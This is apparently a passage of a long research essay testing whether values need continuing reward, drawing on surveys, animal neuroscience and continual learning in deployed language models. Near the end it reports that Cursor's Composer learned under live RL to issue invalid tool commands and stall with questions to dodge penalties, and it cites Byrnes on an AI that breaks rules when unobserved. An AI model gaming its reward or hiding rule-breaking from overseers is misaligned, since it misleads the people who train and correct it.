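Byrnes also points to cultural change, saying that almost everybody in the United States once opposed same-sex marriage and now almost nobody does. He exaggerates, but the change was large and fast, and it seems to have included many people well past their impressionable years.

However, public opinion can shift without anyone changing their mind. In a hypothetical village of 100 adults, 40 support same-sex marriage. Over ten years, 15 adults die, 3 of them supporters, and 15 young people reach adulthood, 11 of them supporters. Support rises from 40 to 48 through replacement alone. If the village now has 60 supporters, changes of mind must account for the other 12.

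In the United States, Kiley and Vaisey found lasting individual changes on all six of their questions about gay rights. They conclude that many Americans changed their minds about same-sex marriage, while support for legal marijuana grew mainly because younger generations replaced older ones. Adults did change in the example Byrnes chose, but a similar shift in public opinion can come mostly from generational replacement.

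People can also change their minds about same-sex marriage without acquiring a new value. A man who has always admired loyal couples might get to know two men who have lived together for thirty years and conclude that they should be able to marry. He is applying the same value to a changed picture of the world. In Byrnes's own terms, this is learning that updates facts, and it doesn't require reward to have changed what the man wants.

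### Why stability does not show freezing

Most of the evidence for settled values is that people give similar answers years apart. The toy learner, which moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward each new reward, shows why this isn't enough to show that values have frozen. Suppose a cue brings a reward of 1 for 100 trials, and then the reward drops to 0.5. The table compares three learners that are identical for the first 60 trials.

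| After trial | Reward | Learning rate 0.1 throughout | Learning rate 0.01 after trial 60 | Learning rate zero after trial 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 110 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 120 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The learner in the third column stays open to change throughout its life, the next has become harder to change, and the last is frozen. If we look only at trials 60 to 100, their values seem equally stable. The open learner kept learning throughout, but its estimate already matched the reward, so it had nothing to correct until the reward changed, and then its estimate changed too.

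Someone who has had the same spouse, job and friends for 15 years is in much the same position as these learners before trial 100. Her survey answers might be stable because she can no longer learn new values, or because her life keeps rewarding the ones she has. People also choose friends and jobs that suit their values, which helps keep the rewards constant. Young adults' circumstances change more, so surveys would find more change in their values even if the learning rate were the same at every age.

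The Watergate comparison held exposure constant, and the young still reacted more strongly, so they seem to have had something like a higher learning rate, at least for political attitudes. A learning rate can fall without a biological switch. Someone who gives every experience equal weight will move her estimate a tenth of the way toward the tenth experience and only a hundredth of the way toward the hundredth, so she becomes steadily harder to change but never freezes.

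Changed answers can mislead as well. Of the 183 items, confidence in the leadership of the US executive branch showed the strongest sign of lasting change. When Kiley and Vaisey examined the surveys separately, φ was 0.95 for people who answered in 2008, 2010 and 2012, whose first and second answers came under different presidents. φ was only 0.57 for those who answered in 2010, 2012 and 2014, all under President Obama.

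The first group shows that these attitudes depended on who was president, though from the second group alone we might have concluded that they were settled. But a person with completely fixed values could trust one president and distrust the next, and so could a frozen language model if its input described a different president. To show that a value has been relearned, researchers need a case in which a person's rewards or surroundings change and the person permanently changes their evaluation of something that has stayed the same.

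### Migration, parenthood and other upheavals

Moving to another country or having a child changes how people spend their days and whose approval matters to them. If adults keep learning from reward, such events should also change what they value. Researchers have measured people's values before and after migration, the birth of a child, an earthquake and a terrorist attack. Leijen and colleagues note that these studies measured values only twice. Two measurements are too few to distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one, which is why Kiley and Vaisey needed three.

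Kiley and Vaisey found lasting changes in General Social Survey answers on how large a family should be and on whether obedience matters more in a child than independent thinking. Neither subject was prominent in politics at the time, and they suggest that becoming a parent might change people's answers. They did not compare new parents with other people, so this is a guess. Even if it is right, a mother who comes to prefer obedience may value independence as much as before, but have learned that small children can get hurt when they don't obey.

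Personality research has followed far more people through such events. *Life events and personality change* combines 44 studies with 121,187 participants and finds that life events have reliable but relatively small effects on personality. Graduation, a first job, a new relationship, marriage and divorce had the strongest effects. *Life events and personality trait change* analyzes seven panel surveys covering 196,256 people and finds, for instance, that people tended to become more conscientious and emotionally stable after starting a new job. Continuous learning roughly predicts this, since a new job rewards punctuality.

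The effects on beliefs are also modest. Edelmann and colleagues cite a study by Broćić and Miles of how higher education changes people's morality. The largest effect in the study was on moral relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on the culture or person. Completing a graduate degree in the humanities, arts or social sciences shifted it by about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with having no college degree.

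An average can hide larger changes in opposite directions. If parenthood makes some people more generous to strangers and others more protective of their own family, the average might hardly move even though most parents have changed. Many of these events also happen in early adulthood, when the impressionable-years hypothesis already predicts change. If people's values responded similarly to the same upheaval at 25 and at 60, that would be stronger evidence that values never freeze.

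These results count against a complete freeze by the mid-20s, since people's values and traits keep changing after that. They are also hard to reconcile with the toy learner with a rate of 0.1, which quickly loses old values whenever its surroundings change. The learner whose rate falls to 0.01, and so keeps learning slowly, seems closest to the survey results.

But small effects might mean only that the rewards didn't change much. Suppose a woman moves from a religious village to a secular city and is still devout 30 years later. If Byrnes is right that imagined approval is innately rewarding, the thought of her mother's pride may reward her every time she prays, however indifferent her neighbors are. Her faith might have lasted because reward still supports it, or because she stopped learning values when she was young. Someone who believes in continuous learning can explain almost any lasting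 value by supposing that its reward never went away. Surveys alone can't test that explanation, because they record what people believe and where they live but not what rewards them.

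## What happens in a brain when the reward stops?

Researchers can't use a survey to remove the rewards from someone's life and see whether her values last, but they can do something close to this with animals. They can stop delivering the food a rat gets for pressing a lever, or keep delivering it and disable part of the brain circuit that responds to it.

Withholding an animal's reward is quite different from deploying a model. When the food stops coming, the rat's brain is still learning, so it learns that pressing the lever no longer brings food. In the toy learner, missing food sets the reward to zero, whereas deployment sets the learning rate to zero. The closest biological parallel to deployment is therefore an animal that can still act after its teaching circuit has stopped working.

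### Extinction has to be learned

When a behavior is no longer rewarded, it fades, which psychologists call extinction. *The Role of the Lateral Habenula in Inhibitory Learning from Reward Omission* describes how a small region called the lateral habenula helps suppress the midbrain's dopamine neurons when an expected reward fails to arrive. After many such dips in dopamine, the animal responds less. Rats with damage to the habenula have trouble extinguishing a previously rewarded response. In another experiment, a drug that inhibited the region impaired extinction when the reward had been cocaine, but not when it had been sugar solution.

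The brain has to learn to stop a behavior that is no longer rewarded, because the behavior doesn't fade on its own. Damage to the systems that support this learning can leave the old behavior in place.

An animal that has stopped working for a reward may still remember how to get it. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, mice pressed a lever to switch on a laser that stimulated their own dopamine neurons. When the laser stopped working, they immediately pressed less, whereas mice that press for food slow down gradually. When the laser worked again, their pressing returned to its earlier level.

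### What dopamine blockers take away

In 1978, Wise and colleagues gave pimozide, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, to rats that pressed a lever for food. The lever still delivered food, but the rats gradually pressed it less, much as undrugged rats do when the food stops. The researchers concluded that the drug had stopped the food from being rewarding.

*Pimozide-Induced Suppression of Responding* (Mason, Beninger and colleagues, 1980) tested this conclusion. If the drug already removes the reward, also removing the food should make no difference. But rats that got the drug and no food stopped pressing sooner than rats that faced only one of these. Learning should also carry over between the two conditions, so a rat that has learned over three drugged sessions that the lever is worthless should press very little when it is undrugged and the food is gone. Instead, rats pressed much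 more after this switch, and so did rats that switched in the opposite direction.

A defender of Wise could reply that extinction depends on context and that being drugged is a context, which might explain why the lesson didn't carry over. The defender could also say that the drug blocks only part of the reward, so removing the food still takes something away. The second explanation doesn't work for the higher dose, because in the first session rats on that dose slowed down more than undrugged rats that got no food, and losing part of a reward should not have a bigger effect than losing all of it.

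Later experiments suggest that dopamine blockers also make rats less willing to work for food. According to *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics*, rats on these drugs work less at a lever but eat as much freely available chow as before, or more. Rats that have eaten beforehand cut back on both, so the drugged rats apparently still want to eat. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argue that dopamine gives rewards their pull on behavior and is not responsible for pleasure or for learning about rewards.

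If they are right about the pull, the objection gains some support, because a brain needs an active signal to motivate it to act, as well as a stored memory of what is good. But that signal could come from a learned value, as it did when the monkeys' dopamine neurons fired in response to a light.

Dopamine blockers are a poor model of deploying a language model with frozen weights, because they interfere with acting as well as learning. If a drug left a dog too listless to greet its owner, we wouldn't conclude that the dog's affection depends on constant reward.

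### Songbirds that keep their song

Songbirds are a better parallel, because researchers can damage a circuit the birds need for learning without stopping them from singing. *Correctness is its own reward* treats a young zebra finch's practice as reinforcement learning in which the bird generates its own reward. Once grown, the bird sings much the same song for the rest of its life.

If an adult finch goes deaf, its song gradually deteriorates. Brainard and Doupe (2000), in *Interruption of a basal ganglia-forebrain circuit prevents plasticity of learned vocalizations*, found that they could prevent this by damaging a circuit that connects the forebrain with the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum. They suggest that deafness produces a misleading teaching signal, which this circuit either generates or passes on. A bird with this damage also loses much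 of its ability to change its song.

McGregor, Grassler and colleagues (2022), in *Shared mechanisms of auditory and non-auditory vocal learning in the songbird brain*, trained adult Bengalese finches by mildly stimulating their skin whenever they sang a chosen syllable in the wrong pitch range. One bird triggered the stimulation on 80% of its attempts at first, but on fewer than 40% by the third day. Six days after training ended, its pitch had returned to where it started. Birds without the circuit's output nucleus could still sing, but they did not learn to shift their pitch.

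When the training stopped, the intact bird lost its new pitch and returned to its original song, so its brain must have kept some record of that song. A frozen language model is more like the birds with the damaged circuit.

A newer experiment complicates this. In *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) used light to suppress dopamine in the song area of the striatum for a tenth of a second at a time, during about 7,500 songs per bird over roughly nine days. The song deteriorated in 7 of 10 birds when the suppression came near the beginning or end of the song's repeated phrase, but in only 1 of 7 when it came in the middle. The damage built up over days and was often worst after the suppression had ended. The affected birds sang as much as before, but some lost nearly every syllable they had learned when young. Xiao and Roberts conclude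 that an adult's song depends on continuing dopamine signals and is not passively retained.

The two results may be compatible. Damaging the circuit removes its teaching signal, whereas a dip in dopamine at the same point in thousands of songs might produce a wrong signal, as deafness seems to. A song could then survive the loss of the signal but not a persistently wrong one. However, this explanation doesn't easily account for a delayed collapse, because suppressing dopamine in the middle of a song usually changes the song at the time, and the change wears off afterward. Researchers could suppress dopamine at the start of the song in birds that had already lost the circuit's output nucleus. If the song still collapsed, dopamine would be doing more than providing a teaching signal through that circuit.

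### Skills in rats

Kawai and colleagues reported in 2015 that rats that had learned to press a lever at set intervals could still do so after losing their motor cortex. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* contrasts this result with its own finding that animals needed the cortex to reach for a food pellet. It suggests that the cortex is necessary for handling objects precisely but not for keeping time. The only one of Kawai's rats that reached for the lever with precise movements got worse without its cortex, which fits this explanation.

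Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, silenced inputs to the striatum in rats. The rats needed the input from motor cortex to learn their lever-pressing movements but not to perform them afterward. When the researchers silenced the input from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, the rats went back to pressing the lever like untrained rats and couldn't relearn the task.

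Motor cortex therefore seems to be needed for learning a movement but eventually not for performing it, at least for this kind of skill. The basal ganglia still take part in the movement itself. Ruan and Yin (2026), in *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time*, found that interrupting basal ganglia output for 12.5 milliseconds was enough to abort a reach, and that a burst of the same length made the reach faster.

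The basal ganglia are also where much of the learning driven by dopamine happens, so the same part of the brain learns from reward and helps produce the behavior. A language model is similar in this respect, because the weights that training adjusts also produce its answers.

### Habits that outlive their purpose

A behavior can last without the animal caring about its result. To test for this, researchers train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food less appealing by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with nausea. They then return the lever but deliver no food. Rats usually press less after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training, which psychologists call a habit (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*). Bar Or and Klavir (2021), in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*,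 report the same effect of training in mice, although *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that it doesn't always replicate in animals.

The moderately trained rat matters more for the comparison with language models. No food arrives during the test, so the rat can't be learning from reward that the lever has become less worthwhile. It must be using what it already knows about the lever and the food. The overtrained rat keeps pressing the lever. If a language model's kindness were a habit like the overtrained rat's, the model might keep reassuring a patient who had asked to hear bad news plainly.

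Such habits are hard to produce in people. In one of five experiments by de Wit and colleagues, people pressed keys for popcorn and M&Ms. Some trained for one day and made about 2,100 presses on average, while others trained for three days and made about 11,400. After eating as much as they wanted of one snack, both groups cut back on pressing for it by similar amounts. More training didn't produce stronger habits in the other four experiments either, including two in which people learned to avoid shocks or loud noise.

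De Wit and colleagues note that longer training might have produced habits, and cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form one. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* also suggests that laboratory training may be too short and too concentrated, and reports a method that does produce habits.

Other researchers noticed that many people didn't adjust after eating their fill, and suggested that the failures occurred because people had already formed habits in a single day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, doubted this, since someone who is full might want popcorn for later. They replaced the snacks with money and turned one of the two outcomes into a loss. Among 107 students, extra training again made no difference, and most people adjusted. Those who didn't were more likely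 to have misunderstood the change.

Habits may still form without always showing in behavior. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people with more practice leaned toward the practiced response when they answered within about a second, but the effect largely disappeared when they took two and a half to three seconds. A person may thus have a habit and override it by thinking about what they want. Habits can also give way later. Bouton (2021) reports in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make an animal attend to its goal again.

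These tasks involve keys and snacks, so they provide little direct evidence about thirty-year commitments. But they make it less plausible that such commitments are merely overtrained habits, because people given a few seconds to think usually act on what an outcome is worth to them now.

### Fears that block their own correction

A man who was bitten by a dog may cross the street whenever he sees one, so he never gets close enough to learn that most dogs are harmless. Avoidance can therefore preserve a fear for decades in a brain that is still able to learn.

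Some fears last even when people meet what they are afraid of. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes explains this with what the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander calls a trapped prior. The Thought Assessors that Byrnes proposes can trigger the innate reactions they predict, such as a racing heart. If the thought of a spider makes a woman's heart race, her racing heart confirms the prediction, so nothing in her brain marks the reaction as a mistake, even if the spider is harmless.

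A small change to the toy learner shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the woman's predicted alarm is 0.9, the spider does nothing, and the learning rate is 0.1. If her actual alarm were zero, the error would be −0.9 and the prediction would fall to 0.81. Halving her fear would take about seven such encounters. Now suppose the prediction itself produces 90% of the alarm it predicts. She feels an alarm of 0.81, so the error is only −0.09 and the prediction falls to 0.891. Halving her fear now takes about 69 encounters. If the prediction produced all of the alarm, her fear would never fade, even though the learning rate is still 0.1.

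Byrnes thinks such a fear may survive thousands of encounters and that changing it might take carefully designed exposure therapy. His mechanism is a hypothesis, and it would preserve a groundless disgust at foreigners as effectively as a fear of spiders.

### Compassion for people who are absent

Byrnes suggests that something related protects compassion. He imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a series of bargains. On the first day, a distant alien gets a speck of dust in its eye, and in return 100,000 people never contract HIV. Byrnes would accept. By the tenth day, the being offers to destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse. Byrnes would refuse, even though nobody would ever know, because the thought of the aliens' suffering would hurt him as immediately as a stubbed toe.

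He contrasts himself with an AI in training whose reward depends only on what others can observe. Such an AI learns that breaking rules brings reward as long as nobody notices.

People also gain from wronging those who are absent, yet most don't gradually learn to be callous. Byrnes again attributes this to the brain's detector of other people, which learns only when someone is actually present. A man who cheats an absent friend may enjoy the money, but this doesn't teach him to stop feeling bad when he thinks of her.

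This protects the feeling but not necessarily the conduct, because the man's desire for money can still grow until it outweighs his guilt. The proposal also offers no protection when the victim is present, as in Millidge's example of slavery, where people saw the suffering every day. Byrnes calls his account oversimplified, but if it is roughly right, human caring lasts partly because the brain pauses learning. The brain does this selectively, whereas a frozen model's weights stay fixed no matter who is present.

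### What would test this for values?

The songbird results show that a brain can keep a learned behavior after losing much of its ability to change it. But a song is a fixed sequence, and caring about someone means working out what would help them in new situations. A bird that keeps its song has kept a policy, but it may or may not have kept anything that evaluates outcomes. The birds that Xiao and Roberts studied also kept singing as much as before while their songs deteriorated, so the drive to do something and the knowledge of how to do it can fail separately.

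Devaluation experiments come closer to measuring motivation, but most of them involve food, and hunger returns every few hours whatever an animal has learned. To test social motivation, researchers would have to let an animal learn to help a companion and then switch off the innate circuit that made helping rewarding. For example, a rat might learn to press a lever that lets a soaked companion in the next compartment climb onto a dry platform. Dulac's laboratory found neurons in mice that help make isolation unpleasant, but researchers would need to find the equivalent for helping.

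They would then silence that circuit and watch each rat's first few choices, before the rat could learn anything new. Some rats would then rescue the companion many times with the circuit silent. Others would spend the same number of days without seeing the companion, then face the choice again with the circuit still silent.

| What the rat's helping depends on | First choices | After many rescues | After days without the companion |
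|---|---|---|---|
| A signal from the innate circuit at the time | Helps less | Helps less | Helps less |
| A learned value that experience still updates | Helps as before | Helps less | Helps as before |
| A learned value that has stopped updating | Helps as before | Helps as before | Helps as before |

Byrnes's proposal about compassion would fit the middle row, since the learned response could change only when the companion was present. The researchers would also have to check that the rat could still recognize its companion and would still work for food. Otherwise, as with pimozide, they might mistake a general unwillingness to work for a loss of interest in the companion.

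A rat that kept pressing might only have a habit. To rule this out, the researchers could move the soaked companion to a compartment that the old lever doesn't open, and give the rat another way to reach its companion, one it had learned in a different setting. If the rat switched to that method while the innate circuit was still silent, it would be flexibly trying to rescue its companion without any current innate reward. That would be strong evidence against the premise that caring resides in whatever is rewarding an animal now.

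## Are deployed language models really frozen?

Comparing a language model to a songbird with a damaged learning circuit assumes that the model no longer learns. Its weights usually do stay fixed during use. But a product such as a chatbot can still change in four ways. It has the text of the current conversation and often a store of notes, and its developer can train the model further or replace it.

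| What changes | Do weights change? | Is a reward involved? | How fast, and for how long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current context | No | Only if scores or signs of approval appear in the text | At once, until the conversation ends |
| Notes and memory stores | No | Not normally | As soon as the system saves a note, until someone deletes it |
| The weights, through training on live use | Yes | Usually, though some research methods do without one | Hours in commercial products, under a second in one research method |
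| The whole model, when a retrained version replaces it | Yes | Usually, during post-training | Every few months at most companies |

The most familiar way for a deployed chatbot to retain information is through saved notes. If a woman tells a chatbot on Monday that her son is allergic to nuts, it may suggest a nut-free cake on Friday because the software saved a sentence about the allergy and put it back into the model's input. Most chat platforms now have some form of textual memory, according to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, and without it a model can't recall earlier conversations. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) write in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field now largely treats continual learning, a system's ability to keep learning while in use, as a problem of managing context.

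A saved note can change what a model does for months without any reward. But it works only by entering the context, so how much notes can do depends on how much a frozen network can learn from its input.

### Learning with fixed weights

The toy learner moved its estimate a tenth of the way toward each reward. A network can follow the same rule without changing a single weight. Suppose a unit's activity feeds back to itself through a connection of strength 0.9, and the latest reward reaches it through a connection of strength 0.1:

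new activity = 0.9 × old activity + 0.1 × reward

If the activity starts at zero and every reward is 1, it rises to 0.10, 0.19 and 0.27, just as the toy learner's estimate did. The learning rate is now a connection strength, which earlier training could have set. Resetting the activity to zero erases everything the unit has learned.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) showed in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* that training can produce networks that learn like this. They used rewards to train recurrent networks on many related tasks and then froze the weights. A recurrent network's activity still carries over from one moment to the next when its weights are frozen. One task copied a 1940s experiment in which monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, only one of which earned food. The monkeys eventually learned to guess on the first try and then keep choosing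 the object that earned food. The frozen network did much the same with images it had never seen.

In another task, the network chose repeatedly between two options that gave rewards with different, unknown probabilities. With its weights fixed, it tried both and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard learning algorithms. When the probabilities changed often, it relied more on recent results. Wang and colleagues found that the learning rates in its activity were orders of magnitude higher than the rate of 0.00005 used to train it. They propose that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex in a similar way, slowly adjusting its connections until its activity can learn by itself.

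*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea in mice that licked to the left or right for water. The better side changed every 60 to 80 trials without warning, so a mouse did well only if it kept track of recent rewards. The mice learned to do this over many sessions.

The researchers then used light to block an enzyme that helps connections strengthen. Blocking it in the orbitofrontal cortex after every choice for 30 sessions made mice learn the strategy more slowly. In five mice that had already mastered the task, the same treatment made no detectable difference. But when the researchers silenced the region's activity instead, the expert mice largely stopped taking past rewards into account.

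Mice therefore needed this kind of plasticity to learn the strategy efficiently, but apparently not to use it. Hattori and colleagues caution that other, shorter-lived changes in connections could still have contributed, and other brain regions could learn as usual. Even so, reward seems able to change an animal's preferences from one minute to the next through a region whose long-term connections are not being strengthened, so fixed weights do not guarantee that a system has stopped learning.

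But the expert mice were still getting water. A frozen language model could do something similar only if its input contained a substitute for the water.

### Do language models learn from rewards in their context?

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) put such a substitute into the prompt. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 played a game in which it had to combine four numbers, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, to make 24. After each attempt, the same model, with a different prompt, scored every step from 0 to 3 for how likely it was to lead to 24. The researchers then added the attempt and its scores to the prompt for the next attempt.

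After 50 rounds, the model had found a correct solution to 90% of the problems. Taking the best of many independent attempts solved 49%, even though that method used a perfect checker. Performance dropped when the researchers removed the rewards. They conclude that language models can do reinforcement learning while in use.

A model might also improve because its earlier attempts give it something to copy. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by showing six models previous attempts at programming tasks and changing only the rewards beside them. Some attempts had their true scores, some had random scores, and some had reversed scores, which made the worst program look like the best.

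A learner that relied on reward should do badly with reversed scores. Yet models did almost as well with them, or with no scores at all, as with true ones. In a version where every condition used exactly the same attempts, the researchers compared 360 combinations of task and model:

| Result | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Attempts with true rewards did not help | 213 |
| They helped, but random or reversed rewards did at least as well | 133 |
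| They helped, and true rewards did better than random and reversed ones | 14 |

Some combinations could be in the last row by chance alone. But one model that Kwon and colleagues examined more closely responded slightly to reward. It repeated its best earlier program in 3.0% of new answers when the program had its true score and in 1.6% when the score was reversed. The program's position in the list had a much larger effect than its score. Moving it to the end, with its true score, raised the figure to 13.2%.

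Song and colleagues removed the rewards, whereas Kwon and colleagues also reversed them, which is a stricter test of whether a model uses them. But Kwon and colleagues tested only small and mid-range models, none known to have more than 100 billion parameters, and a larger model might make more use of the rewards. The evidence so far suggests that language models can read rewards in their context but often learn more from the examples that come with them.

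### Can a frozen model learn something really new?

Wang and colleagues tested frozen networks that had already trained on many similar problems. Byrnes doubts that a network's activity alone, without weight changes, can support the more open-ended learning of a person who spends 20 years becoming an expert. He argued in 2026 that a model can't acquire this ability by imitating a system that has it.

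Byrnes gives the example of a network, similar to a language model, that watches another program learn an Atari game. The program starts out playing at random and improves over a million steps by repeatedly changing its weights. The imitator might learn to copy the program's moves, both as a beginner and as an expert. But if we then freeze the imitator's weights and let it play on, Byrnes doesn't expect it to keep improving and discover strategies it never saw, as the original program might.

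To do that, the frozen imitator would have to use its activity to reproduce the effects of millions of weight changes in a different network. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could work out that network's learning rule and run it, but Byrnes thinks a real network can imitate only a small number of weight changes. He thinks the same limit applies if developers train the network with rewards instead of imitation, since its weights still end up frozen.

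Byrnes illustrates the limit with a thought experiment about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices and vectors. A model is trained on text from which every trace of the subject has been removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that it could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books, though nobody has run this experiment.

His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A language model passes its input through a fixed series of layers each time it produces a token, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones during that pass. If understanding a chapter takes more successive steps than there are layers, the model can't finish in one pass. A student would spend weeks on the same books, and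 her brain would change as she read, so a sentence she couldn't follow in the first week would make sense in the fourth.

#### Would written notes help?

One critic replied that a model can get around this limit by writing things down. Each token it writes becomes part of its next input, so the results from its last layers can reach its first ones. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can carry out up to a million layers of computation in sequence. It could work out what a matrix is, write a short explanation, and use it as a starting point for matrix multiplication.

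But those conclusions have to pass through the tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, far less than the activity that produced it. Byrnes also argues that the notes would be no easier to understand than the textbooks, which already contain good explanations. If a student could send her notes back in time to herself before the course, her earlier self would still need weeks to learn the material.

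The critic answered that a model's notes could suit it better than any textbook. Training with rewards might teach it which explanations it can use, and to try a different one when it gets stuck. The critic agreed that current models are bad at this kind of learning and would fail the linear algebra test, but thought further scaling might change that.

Both sides accept that notes let a model compute for longer, but they disagree about whether this can replace changes to its weights. An experiment could test this by giving one copy of the model the textbooks and unlimited notes, and training another copy on the same books. If only the second copy could solve new problems, that would strongly support Byrnes's view.

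#### What new mathematical results add

Byrnes supported his prediction by observing that language models, despite their other achievements, had not come up with useful new conceptual frameworks in mathematics. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that they have now produced new mathematical insights. This is evidence that language models can do more than repeat existing mathematics, which Byrnes had not denied.

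Such insights don't test Byrnes's prediction about linear algebra, because the models had already trained on an enormous amount of mathematics. Solving an old problem with familiar concepts is different from learning an unfamiliar field from its textbooks. The same essay points out that a mathematician may learn a new area more efficiently than a language model even if the model achieves new insights there. If mathematicians find that models' results introduce fruitful new concepts, Byrnes's supporting observation will no longer hold, although his prediction could still be right.

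His argument is also weaker for values than for knowledge. A model doesn't need to invent a field to start favoring one user's interests over another's. It already has the concepts of loyalty and favoritism, and a few sentences in its context might be enough to make it act on them.

### Writing experience into the weights

If Byrnes is right that deep learning requires weight changes, developers could change the weights during use. One traditional obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new damages what it learned earlier. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that forgetting is less severe in large pretrained models, and that cost and technical difficulty often hold back frequent updates or different updates for different users.

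*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) made such updates very fast by training a second network to read a document and produce an adapter, a compact set of changes to the language model's weights. The adapter was meant to let the model answer questions as it would with the document in its prompt.

On a standard reading test, the model with the adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its context. Producing the adapter took less than a second, while conventional training on questions about the passage took more than 100 seconds. But the researchers mainly used a small model, with about two billion parameters. When they stored the question in the weights and left the passage in the context, the model sometimes found the answer but usually surrounded it with extra text.

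The second network writes an adapter without using any reward. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that developers could use the broader technique, context distillation, to put standing instructions, including safety instructions, into the weights. This could cause lasting changes in a deployed model's behavior without any reward.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues also look for an alternative to reward. They note that reinforcement learning can reduce forgetting but needs an explicit reward function, which is often unavailable.

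Some people at AI companies expected faster progress. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Whether fast adapters count as a satisfying solution depends on what they can store. Recalling a passage is much easier than the years of cumulative learning that Byrnes has in mind.

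### Products that learn from their users

Reward already changes the weights of some commercial models in use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains Tab on which suggestions people accept.

In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

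0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model should show nothing. The real reward is more complicated but follows the same principle.

Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step together take an hour and a half to two hours. A model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted its suggestions 28% more often.

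The company does something similar with Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how they turn users' responses into rewards, adjust all the model's weights, test the result and release it. They can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits survived in people's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

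Composer also learned behaviors its developers didn't want, a case of specification gaming in a product people were using for their work. The developers had been discarding any example in which Composer called a tool, such as a file reader, with an invalid command. It learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers fixed both problems by changing how they calculated the reward.

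Cursor tests each new version of Composer before releasing it, but frequent updates still make oversight harder. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single, static base model.

According to Tab's developers, most companies still replace their models every few months. A replacement doesn't have to be built from the version people have been using. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, and is also training a much larger model from scratch. A model trained from scratch starts without the weights that reward shaped in its predecessor, though developers may train it on data from the older model.

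### What is missing at deployment?

The premise that no reward acts on a deployed model is true of an ordinary chatbot's weights. A user's thanks or complaints can still affect the next answer by appearing in the context. But the model has no built-in source of reward like the brain's, so it receives a reward only if a person or a program puts one into its input.

The weights of Tab and Composer stay frozen for a few hours at a time. A programmer who rejects a suggestion in the morning may be using different weights by the afternoon, and her rejection may have helped to change them. Composer's weights change slightly from one version to the next, and people use each version while the company prepares another. This is much closer to a learner that updates in batches than to a company replacing its model each year with a successor trained on the past year's ratings.

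The rewards still differ from those in a brain. They combine signals from what many users do in response to the model's output, whereas Byrnes's proposed Approval Reward responds to one person's private thoughts. Dopamine also acts within seconds, but these rewards affect only Composer's next version.

The premise is false for Cursor's models despite these differences, because it is about whether reward acts on a deployed system at all. It describes how most companies currently run their products, and a company can change that without redesigning the underlying network.

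## Where does caring reside in a system that nothing is rewarding?

Apart from a few products such as Cursor's, deployed language models run for months without any reward changing their weights. According to the objection's third premise, whatever is rewarding a system now determines where its caring resides, so these models would have no place for caring. Whether that is right depends on what it takes to want something, which philosophers disagree about.

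Their theories are easier to compare on particular cases. Suppose Ruth wants her brother to recover from an operation, and for one hour a drug silences her innate reward circuits and the learning signals that depend on them. She can still remember her brother, think about him and phone the hospital. No real drug is this selective, since dopamine blockers also make animals less willing to work. The other cases are a language model while developers are training it with rewards to advise patients, and the same model once people are using it, with its weights frozen.

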